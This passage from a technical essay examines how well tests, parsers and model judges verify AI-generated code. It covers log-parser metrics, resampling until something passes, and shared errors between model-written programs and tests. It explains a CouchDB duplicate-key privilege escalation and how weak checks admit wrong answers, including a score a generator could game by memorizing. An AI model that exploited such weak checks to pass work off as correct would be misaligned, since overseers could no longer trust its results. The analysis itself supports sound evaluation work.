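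Parsing accuracy has the opposite problem, because it penalizes every difference equally. Piet, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Parsing for Security Logs*, observe that a parser loses credit for splitting a network address and port into two fields where the reference has one, even though two fields may be more useful. They consider over-general templates the worse error. If one template covers two kinds of message, one value can end up inside another, such as an IP address inside a username, and the two are hard to separate later. Their own group score gives a message zero if its group contains messages that do not belong, but partial credit if the group is only too small.

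The right score also depends on what the parsed logs will be used for. *Impact of Log Parsing on Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection* (2023) found that more accurate parsing does not necessarily make faults easier to detect. Detection depends on whether the parsed messages still distinguish normal from abnormal behavior.

### When the reference itself is in doubt

A log's true templates are in the source code of the program that wrote it. *A Story About Cohesion and Separation* (Qin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have this code for only 3 of the 16 systems in a standard collection of logs. For the rest, people label the messages by hand and disagree about the details, such as whether "true" and "false" are values.

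Qin and colleagues scored six parsers against five published versions of the labels. On the OpenStack log, the parsing accuracy of LUNAR, which uses a language model, ranged from about 0.44 to 0.96 depending on the label version. On 8 of the 14 logs, the choice of labels changed which parser came first.

They propose a score that needs no labels. For each message, d_in is the number of words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to get from the message to its own template. The corresponding distance to the nearer of the two neighboring templates in alphabetical order is d_out. The message scores

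(d_out − d_in) / max(d_out, d_in),

so it does well if it is close to its own template and far from the others. On half of the 14 logs, this score picked the same best parser as the template-level F1 for grouping. It agreed with the stricter F1, which also requires the exact template, on only three.

The formula rewards memorization. Suppose a log contains "User alice logged in", "User bob logged in" and "Disk full". The correct template for Alice's message, `User <*> logged in`, is one word away from it, and `Disk full` is four words away, so the message scores 0.75. A parser that uses each message as its own template has a distance of zero and gets the maximum score of 1. As a plausibility check, the score can help someone choose among honest attempts at a parser, but it would be a poor target for a generator to optimize.

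Published results may also be a poor guide to how parsers perform on logs outside the standard collection. Beck, Landauer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 methods in *System Log Parsing with Large Language Models* and found that all the papers used some version of that collection. Two studies that also tried other logs found that many leading parsers did well on the standard logs but poorly on the others.

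### Matryoshka and the overlap check

Piet and colleagues built Matryoshka, in which a language model writes a parser for a log once and ordinary code then does the parsing. The model receives groups of similar lines that no existing template matches and proposes a template for each group. Each value in a template gets a regular expression that describes its format, such as that of a date or an IP address, instead of a `<*>` that matches anything.

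Matryoshka first checks that proposals are valid, then prefers those that match the most lines in the new group and the fewest lines it has already parsed. If a new template still matches lines that belong to an older one, it may be too general. Matryoshka keeps it if the two templates differ only in the patterns for their values, because the new one may be needed for malformed values. Otherwise, it uses a model to check from sample lines whether both templates describe the same kind of message. If they do, the new template replaces the older one; if not, Matryoshka rejects it or asks the user.

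This check catches an overly general template only if it conflicts with another template. For example, `Database connection <*>` would pass if the log contained only failed database connections. An overly specific template usually conflicts with no other, so it stays until a broader one replaces it.

Piet and colleagues tested the result by running up to ten typical security queries on each of five kinds of log. On average, 96% of the lines a query returned were correct, and the query found 95% of the lines it should have. Most errors occurred because Matryoshka gave the same field two names. For example, it usually called a program's working directory `current_working_directory` but sometimes `cwd`, so a search for one name missed the lines with the other. When the queries used the field names of a public standard with tens of thousands of fields, the two averages fell to 66% and 69%, because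 Matryoshka often matched its fields to the wrong standard ones.

The 96% and 95% figures are probably somewhat too high. Piet and colleagues made the reference parsers by correcting Matryoshka's output, so any error they missed would count as correct. They also ran the queries on the same lines Matryoshka had used to build its parsers, so overly specific templates were not tested on new messages, where they might fail.

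### Sieve and the scripts that ran cleanly

Sieve, by Luo and colleagues, has no permanent parser. For each question, such as which addresses had ten failed logins within five minutes, a language model writes a script that reads the raw log. Sieve scans the script for forbidden operations, runs it, and checks that the output has the expected number of columns and the expected type of data in each. If any step fails, Sieve sends the error message back to the model, up to four times.

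These checks are similar to "five fields and a numeric amount", and they do help. On 133 queries about five kinds of log, Sieve's most expensive configuration had an average F1 of 0.95 with retries and 0.72 without them, calculated from the lines or rows that each script returned. The retries repaired scripts that crashed, printed the wrong format or contained a forbidden operation.

The checks cannot detect a well-formed wrong answer. When Luo and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to write the scripts, the scripts' average score was 0.84, and none triggered a retry. Every script that scored zero ran to the end, passed the checks and returned the wrong rows.

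Someone reading the output carefully would also miss some of the wrong answers. One query was for messages that break the ordering rules of DHCP, the protocol that gives devices their network addresses. The script wrongly allowed several kinds of message after the one that ends an exchange. Of the violations it reported, 99.8% were real, but it found only 19% of all violations. Someone who checked 20 of its results would most likely have found nothing wrong.

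Giving the model more information about the input improved its parsers where checks on the output could not. A script that searches only for "Failed password for root" returns tidy results but misses every failed login that the log records as "authentication failure". The average F1 rose from 0.76 when the model was given a single sample line from the log to 0.94 when it was given an example of every message format that a simple program could find.

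People in a hurry make the same mistake. Luo and colleagues wrote short scripts themselves to simulate an analyst with only a few minutes. On one seemingly simple query, their script returned 42,000 of the 152,000 lines it should have found. On the complex queries, their scripts averaged 0.66, compared with 0.90 for Sieve.

### A parser that decides which tests passed

A parser error can do more damage when the parser is part of a verifier. To grade a patch, a benchmark runs the project's tests and reads from the printed output which ones passed. *SWE-Bench++*, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues generate automatically from open-source projects, covers 3,971 repositories in 11 programming languages, and some of these print their results in unusual formats. Wang and colleagues use fixed patterns for the common test tools. For the rest, they proceed as follows:

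1. A language model writes a Python parser for the project's test output.
2. The system runs the parser on sample output. If it crashes or reports an implausible number of tests, the system sends this information back to the model, which revises the parser.
3. A language model changes assertions in the code so that certain tests must fail.
4. The system accepts the parser only if it now reports those tests as failed.

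To see why the count is not enough, imagine a project that prints "ok" or "FAIL" before the name of each test, and this parser:

```python
import re

def parse_log(log):
    names = re.findall(r"(?:ok|FAIL)\s+(\w+)", log)
    return {name: "passed" for name in names}
```

The function finds every test, so the count is right, but it reports every test as passed. A benchmark with this parser would accept any patch that lets the tests run. The deliberately failing tests expose the fault, because the parser reports them as passed too.

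Deliberate failures test a parser only on the kinds of failure that someone injects. A parser that treats every status except "FAIL" as a pass would pass step 4, then count a timed-out test as passed. GenProg's check had a similar fault, counting crashes of the PHP test script as passes. Wang and colleagues also run each reference solution three times and keep the task only if the results agree. This removes tests with unstable results, but a parser that makes the same mistake every time still passes.

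Without the model-written parsers, the benchmark would have lost about 16% of its 11,133 tasks. That figure measures how much unusual output the parsers can handle, not how often they are right.

### A format with an answer key

The HTML standard is unusual because it defines what a parser must build from any text, however malformed. Developers of browsers and parsing libraries also share a conformance suite, html5lib-tests, which pairs inputs with the correct results. In 2025 the programmer Emil Stenström used coding agents to build JustHTML, an HTML5 parser in Python that passes all of the suite's roughly 9,200 tests.

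The shortcuts from the payments example would not work here. A parser that drops a malformed element, or fills in a default, produces a tree of elements that does not match the test's expected tree. The expected trees also come from people who had nothing to do with JustHTML, so the trees do not contain its generator's misunderstandings.

Still, the agents could run the whole suite while they worked, so a perfect score on it does not measure performance on unseen pages. Stenström also had an agent write a fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of malformed documents, and used it to make the parser more robust. A fuzzer can find crashes without knowing the correct output, but finding documents that JustHTML misreads without crashing requires comparing its output with that of a trusted parser.

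### When two parsers disagree

Two parsers can pass all their tests and still read an unusual input differently. Security researchers call this a parser differential. It becomes dangerous when one program checks the data and another acts on it.

Suppose one program checks that no payment in the file exceeds 1,000, using the parser that enters 0 for amounts it cannot read. Another program makes the payments, and its parser handles quoted commas correctly. Anyone who puts a comma in the name can get a payment of 9,000 past the limit, because the checking program reads the amount as 0.

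The database CouchDB had a flaw like this until 2017. Its user accounts were JSON documents, and an attacker could list the account's roles twice:

```json
{"name": "eve", "roles": ["_admin"], "roles": []}
```

The JSON standard advises against repeated names but does not define which value counts. An attacker could exploit this in CouchDB by repeating a name in the data for a new account. The JavaScript code that checked new accounts used the last value, an empty list, and accepted the account. The Erlang code that granted permissions used the first value, which made the attacker an administrator. Neither reading violated the standard, so a conformance test of either parser would not have revealed the problem.

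Language models are likely to make disagreements between parsers more common, because it is now easy to generate a new parser for each program instead of sharing one library. The new parser gives the same results as the old one on ordinary input, so ordinary tests don't reveal the differences.

The HTML standard warns that writing a parsed document back out as HTML and parsing it again may not produce the same tree, even if both parsers follow the standard exactly. Websites remove scripts from users' posts by parsing each post, deleting anything dangerous and writing the rest back out as HTML, which the reader's browser then parses again. Attackers have exploited differences between the two parses with posts that contain no script when the website checks them but do contain one when the browser displays them.

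## Sampling until something passes

When a program fails its tests, the easiest remedy is to generate new ones until one passes. Researchers call this resampling, or rejection sampling. It doesn't require knowing why the first program failed, and a model that is usually wrong on its first attempt can look very capable after a hundred. With a weak verifier, however, the chance of ending up with a correct program levels off below 100%, no matter how many samples the model generates.

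### The success formula

As before, p is the probability that a program is correct, now called the solve rate, and f is the false-positive rate. The true-acceptance rate t is the share of correct programs that the verifier accepts, which the earlier formula for precision called a. One draw gives a correct program that passes with probability tp, and a wrong program that passes with probability f(1 − p). The probability that the program passes, right or wrong, is therefore

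s = tp + f(1 − p).

Suppose the draws are independent, and the user takes the first program that passes but gives up after N draws. For the search to end well on the third draw, the verifier must reject two programs and then accept a correct one, which has probability (1 − s)²·tp. Adding up the corresponding terms from the first draw to the Nth gives a geometric series, and its sum is

success = (tp / s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

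The first factor, the precision tp/s, does not depend on N. The second factor, the probability that at least one program passes, tends to 1 as N grows, so success rises toward tp/s. Coverage, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, tends to 1 for any task that the generator can solve at all.

In the earlier example of 100 programs (p = 30%, t = 100%, f = 10%), success is 30% after one draw, 73% after five and 80% after ten. Coverage reaches 97% after ten draws, but success never exceeds 81%.

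*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this formula and a longer one for several generators that share a budget. The result is the same if the user draws all N programs first and then picks one of the passing ones at random. With this random choice, drawing more programs after one has passed does not improve the result.

It is easier to see what the verifier contributes by writing the precision as odds, the chance that a passing program is correct divided by the chance that it is wrong:

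odds = p/(1 − p) · t/f.

The same test suite can be adequate for an easy task and nearly useless for a hard one, because the verifier multiplies the generator's odds of being correct by t/f. If t is 100% and f is 10%, that factor is ten. On an easy task with p = 20%, the odds rise from 1 to 4 to 10 to 4, so the ceiling is 71%. On a hard task with p = 1%, they rise from 1 to 99 to 10 to 99, and the ceiling is 9%. To reach a precision of 90%, the easy task needs an f of at most 2.8%, and the hard one needs about 0.11%.

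False negatives matter little to someone who can keep generating programs, but only if f is zero. Otherwise they lower the ceiling, because the search goes on longer and has more chances to end with a wrong program. By the formula, if the verifier rejects half of the correct programs for the easy task, the ceiling drops from 71% to 56%.

Some verifiers give a score instead of a verdict, and the user decides how high a score is good enough. A stricter threshold lowers both the share of correct answers that pass (t) and the share of wrong answers that pass (f). A plot of all the resulting pairs is called an ROC curve. *ROC-n-reroll* (2026) proves that the shape of this curve determines the accuracy, on a given problem, of both resampling and best-of-N, where the user draws N answers and takes the one with the highest score. Resampling is more accurate for the same amount of computation, but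 both methods approach the same limit as computation increases. In general, nobody can predict that limit from results with few samples. Iyengar works out one reason for best-of-N, which is that the limit depends on how often the very highest-scoring answers are correct, and a small sample contains few of those answers.

### When tasks differ in difficulty

A longer search doesn't change precision on a single task, but it lowers precision across many tasks. Suppose a team has 1,000 easy tasks with p = 20% and 1,000 hard ones with p = 1%, and the verifier accepts every correct program and 10% of the wrong ones. The table gives the expected results if the team draws up to N programs for each task and keeps the first that passes.

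| Samples per task, up to | Tasks with a correct program among N | Correct program accepted | Wrong program accepted | Nothing accepted | Wrong share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 | 210 | 179 | 1,611 | 46% |
| 5 | 721 | 616 | 629 | 755 | 50% |
| 10 | 988 | 750 | 897 | 353 | 54% |
| 20 | 1,171 | 796 | 1,103 | 101 | 58% |
| 100 | 1,634 | 806 | 1,194 | 0 | 60% |

The share of wrong programs rises because easy tasks usually get a passing program sooner than hard ones. After five rejections, the chance that a task is easy has fallen from 50% to 26%. After 20, nearly all the remaining tasks are hard, and a program that passes on the 21st attempt has only an 11% chance of being correct. Going from 20 samples to 100 gives the team 10 more correct programs and 91 more wrong ones. Someone who looked only at the second column would think the extra samples had solved another 463 tasks.

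Real tasks differ in difficulty at least this much. In an example from Iyengar, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, attempts 128 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and succeeds on 27% of attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would give coverage of 96%. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

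The number of attempts is useful information about an accepted program, and a team can easily record it. A program that passed on the first attempt deserves more trust than one that passed the same tests on the fortieth.

### What a wrong answer costs

Whether 806 correct programs are worth 1,194 wrong ones depends on the harm a wrong program does. Count each correct program as a gain of 1, each wrong one as a loss of c, and no program as 0. If q is the probability that a passing program is correct, submitting it gains q − c(1 − q) on average. This is positive only if

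q > c / (1 + c).

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, then c = 1 and the threshold is 50%. At c = 4, the threshold is 80%. Benchmarks that score a wrong answer the same as no answer implicitly set c = 0, which makes submitting always worthwhile.

The rule applies to each attempt separately. With c = 1, the team in the table should allow two attempts per task, for a net gain of 38. On the third attempt, slightly more than half of the programs that pass are wrong, so the net gain starts to fall. With c = 4, precision is too low even on the easy tasks, where it is below 80%, so the team should not use this verifier.

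With c = 1, a team that knew which tasks were easy could sample those until something passed, skip the hard ones and gain 429 instead of 38.

### How far a weak model can get

Stroebl and colleagues also ran their HumanEval experiment on MBPP, a set of simple Python problems with its own extended test suite, MBPP+. The models included small open ones such as Vicuna 7B and CodeGen, members of the Code Llama, Llama 3.1 and Command families, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. On HumanEval, they collected at least 200 programs per task from most models, and 1,000 from Command Light, a weak model that often failed to produce any passing program. On MBPP, they collected 50 per task.

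Models that were right less often on a single attempt also had a higher share of wrong programs among those that passed, and the relationship was close to linear across model families. This limits what a weak model can achieve by resampling. If its passing programs are right less often than a strong model's first attempts, the weak model cannot catch up, even with unlimited samples. Several of the weaker models could not match GPT-4o for this reason.

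They then added a penalty for wrong programs. For the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, they took 200 programs per HumanEval task and simulated a search that stops at the first pass, with every attempt limit from 1 to 200. They repeated this 1,000 times with the programs in random order. With a penalty of 4 for each wrong program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though attempts carried no penalty. When the penalty was high enough, making no attempts was best.

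The cause is the same as in the table above. Most tasks were either easy or hard for a given model, with few in between. In a simplified version based on Llama 3.1 8B, Stroebl and colleagues treat 58% of the HumanEval tasks as easy, with a solve rate of 87%, and the rest as hard, with a solve rate of 13%. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of the wrong ones. A program that passes on the first attempt then has an 84% chance of being correct. If the first pass comes on the second attempt, the chance is 58%, and if it comes on the third, 42%. At c = 4, only the first attempt is worth making. At c = 10, a passing program would need a 91% chance of being correct, so even the first attempt is not worth making.

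In a separate experiment, Stroebl and colleagues asked the models to follow a style rule, such as a naming convention, a limit on line length or a comment on every line. For every model and every rule they tried, programs that passed only the original tests broke the rule more often than programs that also passed the extended ones. Harder tasks may explain part of the difference, since a model may follow style rules less reliably when it has trouble with the problem. Either way, a maintainer who accepts programs that pass only the original tests gets code that is both wrong and harder to read.

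Several details limit how far these results extend:

- The effect comes largely from tasks with poor tests. It was stronger in the 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, where more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong. A project with thorough tests would have a higher ceiling.
- Some of the errors are debatable. One HumanEval task does not make clear what to do with an empty list, and the extended tests reject a program that reports an error instead of returning an empty list.
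- For the weakest models, many tasks had no passing program at all, so the ceiling on those tasks is unknown.
- The best number of attempts varied. For Llama 3.1 70B, the wrong share rose steeply with more attempts, but for Code Llama and Command it rose slowly, which made longer searches worthwhile when errors were cheap. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.
- They did not check whether the models had seen the original tests in training, and they have no evidence about what a wrong program costs in practice.

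The models are also old, and current ones solve nearly all such problems on the first attempt. But the ceiling will be low for a model of any age wherever its solve rate is low and the tests are weak.

### Two hundred and fifty attempts at a bug

Much of the enthusiasm for resampling comes from measurements of coverage. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem and found that coverage kept growing throughout. Google's very small Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the programming problems in CodeContests with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench with simpler fixes, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt.

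Resampling could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for about $11 in total. One attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

These results are consistent with the ceiling because a task counts as solved if any sample passes the benchmark's own tests. A user with an open bug does not have the tests that come with the developers' fix, so they need another way to find the right patch among 250.

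The tests also accept some wrong patches, and more attempts make it more likely that one will pass. If the model cannot solve an issue, but each of its patches has a 1% chance of passing anyway, the chance that at least one of 250 passes is 92%. Brown and colleagues did not measure how many issues counted as solved only because a wrong patch passed, so the 56% is probably too high by an unknown amount. They did find that 11.3% of the issues had unreliable tests, which could pass a patch on one run and fail it on another. Removing those issues barely changed the results.

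They also found that for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct, for instance because a problem has several valid answers and the tests allow only one. On such problems, resampling becomes partly a search for a program that happens to print the expected answer.

The difference between finding a correct answer and recognizing it was clearest in mathematics. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.4% at 10,000. Brown and colleagues also tried to pick one answer without knowing the solution. They used either a reward model, which is trained to score answers, or a vote for the most common answer, which misses a correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples. The best of these methods raised accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the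 same range.

For proofs in Lean, the proof checker could pick out correct answers almost perfectly. So f is practically zero, the ceiling is close to 100%, and an increase in coverage is a real improvement.

### Stronger models and their mistakes

Iyengar finds that on HumanEval, wrong programs from stronger models pass the original tests more often, which at first seems to contradict the result about weak models. The rate ranges from 1.5% for Vicuna 7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and its rank correlation with model accuracy is 0.97 across 17 models. The pattern also holds for ten models on MBPP and three on CodeContests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan had already released the HumanEval and MBPP programs, so only the CodeContests data is new.

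The two results concern different quantities: Iyengar measures f, whereas Stroebl and colleagues measure the wrong share of passing programs. A stronger model can have a higher f and still have better precision because it writes far fewer wrong programs. Suppose the weaker model is right 5% of the time and the stronger one 85%, and each writes 1,000 programs:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
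| Correct programs, all of which pass | 50 | 850 |
| Wrong programs | 950 | 150 |
| f | 1.5% | 31% |
| Wrong programs that pass | 14 | 47 |
| Wrong share of passing programs | 22% | 5% |

The stronger model gets more than three times as many wrong programs past the tests, but it also gets many more correct ones past them. In the odds formula, t/f is about 21 times lower for the stronger model, but p/(1 − p) is about 108 times higher.

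f is probably higher for strong models because they tend to fail on rare inputs, while weak models crash more often. Precision would fall if a new model's mistakes became harder to detect faster than they became rarer.

If a stronger model's wrong answers pass more often, a team can correct for this by adjusting the passing threshold when the verifier gives scores, but an ordinary test suite has no threshold to adjust. Iyengar compared two Llama models on mathematics problems, using 19 reward models as verifiers. When both models had the same threshold, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of the 19 verifiers. When Iyengar set the threshold separately for each model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often with only 9, about what chance would produce.

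### Planning with a small labeled sample

Iyengar turns the formula into a planning method called SPLIT. The team first draws a pilot sample, typically 8 to 64 programs per task, and records which are correct and which the verifier accepts. From these counts, SPLIT estimates how p, t and f vary across tasks and how often different models fail on the same tasks. It then predicts the success of each plan that fits the budget, such as many samples from a small model or a few from a large one, and picks the best.

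On tasks outside the pilot, across seven benchmarks, the plans were within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight. Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one test. For example, always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH with a simulated verifier, because a small budget did not cover even one sample from that model. On CodeContests with its real public tests, though, the same rule was 0.3 points behind SPLIT, a difference that could be due to chance.

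On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B tend to fail on the same problems. Combining them raised coverage by 1.6 points, compared with about 5 points if their failures had been independent. This overlap limits how much it helps to switch to a second model when the first keeps failing.

On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar used a language model to score patches from one agent. With a single attempt per issue, accepting only patches that scored at least 0.5 lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected some correct patches. SPLIT therefore uses no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. But the share of resolved issues counts no patch and a wrong patch as equally bad (c = 0). A team that would rather have no patch than a wrong one might want the filter even for a single attempt.

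SPLIT can also stop working on a task as soon as one program passes. On CodeContests, this used 5% to 25% less of the budget with about the same success rate. Using the remaining budget on tasks that had no passing program yet raised the success rate by 0.56 points on average. Stopping early doesn't address wrong programs that pass, since a false positive ends work on a task just as a correct program does.

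The main practical obstacle is the pilot, because someone has to know which programs are correct. For new software, the verifier was weak because the team lacked the knowledge needed to judge that. The team also has to repeat the pilot whenever the generator changes. The formula assumes that samples for the same task are independent, so it can be wrong when a model keeps producing near-copies of one program. Iyengar also examines repeated calls to model judges, which can lower precision when the judges share blind spots.

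### Changing the solve rate or the verifier

Drawing more samples doesn't change p, t or f, but the same computing budget could be used to change them. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) tried to raise p. They tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on recent contest problems that it solved at least once in 512 attempts but less than 70% of the time. Before attempting a problem, the model trained on easier practice problems it had written, each with a reference program to check answers against. This training did not use the target problem's tests.

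The study compared practice with resampling under verifiers of different strengths, some of which rejected exactly 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the wrong programs. Resampling improved with more samples mainly when the verifier was strong. This fits the formula, which gives a ceiling of 31% for a problem with p = 10% even if the verifier rejects 75% of wrong programs. Practice worked about equally well at every verifier strength, and it raised the share of correct programs by 35 percentage points with no verifier at all. But it gave almost no benefit on problems the model solved in at most 10% of attempts. On those problems, resampling with a strong verifier was slightly better because it could still find the rare correct program.

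Another option is to use the extra computation for checking. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro draw many answers to reasoning problems and verify them itself. Its performance kept improving as they scaled this up, and surpassed that of OpenAI's o1-Preview. The ceiling applies to a fixed verifier, so a method whose verifier gets better as computation increases can keep improving for longer.

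### When resampling still pays

The best reply to the case against resampling is that the ceiling often does not matter, for example when the false positive rate f is close to zero. Iyengar proves that, after N samples, false positives can lower the chance of success by at most N·f. With f = 0.01% and 100 samples, the loss is at most one percentage point, so the user can treat the verifier as perfect. Verifiers other than proof checkers can also have a low f. On most of the CodeContests problems that Iyengar examined, the public tests accepted none of the wrong programs, although on a few they accepted many.

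However, it is hard to know whether f is low enough. Even if a verifier rejects all 100 wrong programs it is tested on, f could plausibly be as high as 3%. At that rate, a search of 100 attempts on a task the model cannot solve has a 95% chance of accepting a wrong program. Longer searches require testing the verifier on proportionally more wrong programs.

Resampling also makes sense when errors do little harm. If c = 0 in the formula, increasing N never reduces expected success. Setting c to 0 is a reasonable approximation for a chart that the user will look at anyway, or for a script whose result someone can easily check, but a poor one for a parser that feeds a payment system.

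Finally, the system may abstain. The calculations with c = 1 allow this, since the team can stop after two attempts and leave a task unsolved. Abstaining is more effective if the team knows beforehand which tasks are hopeless. In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) calculates where one more attempt helps most if the verifier is perfect. If the team decides in advance how many attempts each task gets, attempt k + 1 adds p(1 − p)ᵏ to the chance of solving a task, which is greatest at p = 1/(k + 1). A tenth attempt adds 3.9 percentage points if p is 10%, but only 0.9 points if p is 1% and 0.1 points if p is 50%. The hardest tasks should therefore get few attempts, although at least 13 of the 221 papers that Bae surveyed give them the most.

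Acting on this requires an estimate of p for each problem. With estimates from a related model's past runs, Bae raised the share of solved problems in the hardest set from 14% to 27%, with the same average of 16 attempts per problem. Without such estimates, no strategy did better than trying all unsolved problems in turn. The gain almost disappeared when the verifier accepted 5% of wrong answers. On a problem with p = 1%, such a verifier accepts about five wrong answers for every correct one, and the search ends at the first answer it accepts.

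## When models write the tests or judge the code

New programs often have no tests, so a language model writes those too, or a second model reads the code and decides whether it is correct. This saves a lot of work, but the verifier may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code.

A model tends to misunderstand the same requests each time, perhaps because the wording is unclear, so the tests it writes can miss mistakes in its own programs. Suppose a model misunderstands one request in five, and writes the program and its tests in separate conversations. If the misunderstandings were independent, both the program and the tests would be wrong for 4% of requests, and only one of them for 32%. In the 32%, the program would usually fail the tests, revealing the problem. If the model always makes the same mistake in the program and the tests, both are wrong for 20% of requests, and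 all of these wrong programs pass.

Correlated errors like these raise the false-positive rate f on the requests where the generator is usually wrong. They can also reduce the true-acceptance rate t to zero, because tests based on a misunderstanding reject correct programs.

### Wrong expected outputs

Models are much better at writing a test's input than its expected output, which is an instance of the test oracle problem. In *Nexus*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, write tests from the task descriptions in seven benchmarks, and then examined the faulty tests by hand. On six of the benchmarks, 80% to 91% of the faulty tests had a wrong expected output, and the rest had an invalid input. On the seventh, none of the faulty tests had an invalid input.

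The model's expected outputs on HumanEval were right 72% of the time. If errors in different tests were independent, all the tests in a suite of five would be right only 19% of the time. A suite with even one wrong test would reject every correct program, so a user cannot simply require programs to pass all the generated tests.

Huang and colleagues try to repair the tests. Several copies of a model, each with different instructions, first discuss the expected outputs. The model then writes a program for the task, runs the tests on it, and uses the error from any failed test to revise that test. With GPT-4.1-mini on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, 57.7% of the expected outputs were correct, compared with 46.3% for the best earlier method.

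A model wrote the program from the task description, although Huang and colleagues describe the program as a source of truth independent of that description. If the program contains the model's misunderstanding, the procedure can turn a correct test into a wrong one. The higher accuracy suggests that the procedure fixes more tests than it breaks.

### Choosing by agreement

An older method uses generated tests without relying on any single one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, proceed as follows:

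1. A model writes many programs for a task and, separately, many tests. For HumanEval, there were 100 programs and up to 500 tests per task.
2. CodeT runs every program on every test.
3. It groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
4. It multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass, and picks any program from the group with the highest score.

The method assumes that the programs and tests are independent random samples, and that wrong programs rarely agree by chance. If so, correct programs form one large group, while wrong ones are scattered over many small groups.

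Multiplying the number of programs in a group by the number of tests they pass can correct for faulty tests. One HumanEval task asks whether all numbers in a list are below a threshold. A group of 61 correct programs passed 218 tests, while a group of 30 programs that mishandled the boundary passed 226. Counting only tests would have favored the incorrect group, but the correct group had the higher score, 13,298 to 6,780.

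With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, CodeT raised the share of HumanEval tasks solved with one submission from 47.0% to 65.8%. On the much harder CodeContests, the share rose from 0.7% to 2.1%. Code-davinci-002 is obsolete, but researchers still use CodeT's idea. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) uses CodeT as a baseline, and *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the same kind of agreement to discard invalid tests.

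CodeT fails when many of a model's programs and tests share the same misunderstanding. Suppose a company wants a function that takes an employee's first and last day off and counts the days of leave. Someone who is away from March 3 to March 5 uses three days, but subtracting the dates gives two. A model writes ten programs, of which six subtract the dates, three count correctly and one crashes. It also writes ten tests, and seven of them expect the result of subtraction.

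| Group | Programs | Tests passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts the dates | 6 | 7 | 42 |
| Counts both the first and last day | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The wrong group wins easily. More samples would not help, because the right group can win only through an unusual draw, and such draws become rarer as the samples grow. Better information does help, for example if someone who knows the leave rules writes the tests. If eight of the ten tests are then right, the right group wins by 24 to 12 with half as many programs.

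CodeT also ranked wrong programs first on a HumanEval task that asks for a list in descending order if the sum of its first and last values is even, and in ascending order if it is odd. The description is ambiguous, and four programs added up the whole list. They passed 138 tests, while three correct programs passed 158. CodeT multiplies the number of programs by the number of tests passed, so the wrong group scored 552 and the correct group 474. With the weaker model used in this example, CodeT had at least one correct program but did not rank it first on 53 of the 164 tasks. Chen and colleagues attribute about a fifth of these cases to problems such as ambiguous descriptions, missed corner cases and missing import statements, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the description.

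The tests can come from a different model than the code. CodeGen solved 36.7% of the HumanEval tasks with its own tests and 47.7% with tests by code-davinci-002, a stronger model. But the stronger model's tests are also more accurate, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the tests' errors being more independent of the code's errors.

### A false statement in the request

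In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately created shared errors by adding a false statement to programming tasks, such as that the input list is already sorted. They left the hidden tests unchanged. For each task, a model wrote 64 programs and a verifier model wrote tests, both from the altered request. A selector then chose the program that passed the largest share of the verifier's tests.

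Across eleven combinations of models and benchmarks, the false statement lowered the share of tasks with a correct final program by 8.4 percentage points, with a drop in all eleven. The share fell partly because the model wrote fewer correct programs, but selection also got worse. The share of tasks where the selector picked a wrong program although a correct one was available rose by 4.3 points. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval+, it rose from 4.7% to 12.0%.

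The generated tests help explain this. With the original requests, 41% of that model's tests that used a list had an unsorted one, which can expose a program that relies on sorted lists. With the false statement, the share fell to 22%. With a true but irrelevant sentence added instead, it was 42%, so the extra text alone did not cause the drop.

He and colleagues also kept one set of programs fixed and removed the false statement only from the request for tests. The selector then missed available correct programs 3 to 8 percentage points less often, depending on which model wrote the tests. Adding more tests based on the false statement did not help. On HumanEval+, going from 5 tests to 30 made almost no difference.

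Other remedies had similar results. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on HumanEval+, the selected program was correct 77.0% of the time under the false statement. Adding more tests from the same source raised this to 78.0%, and adding more programs lowered it to 76.7%. A separate check of each program's robustness, which did not rely on the statement being true, gave the best result, 82.4%. This was about the same as the original selector's 82.1% without a false statement.

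When a request falsely says that a list is sorted, a program that relies on this claim will fail on the real data, and a verifier that relies on the same claim will not detect the failure, even though the program arguably does only what the request allows. He et al. do not estimate how often real requests contain false statements. They tested older and mostly small models, though the effect also appeared in the largest of them.

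### Scripts that search for text

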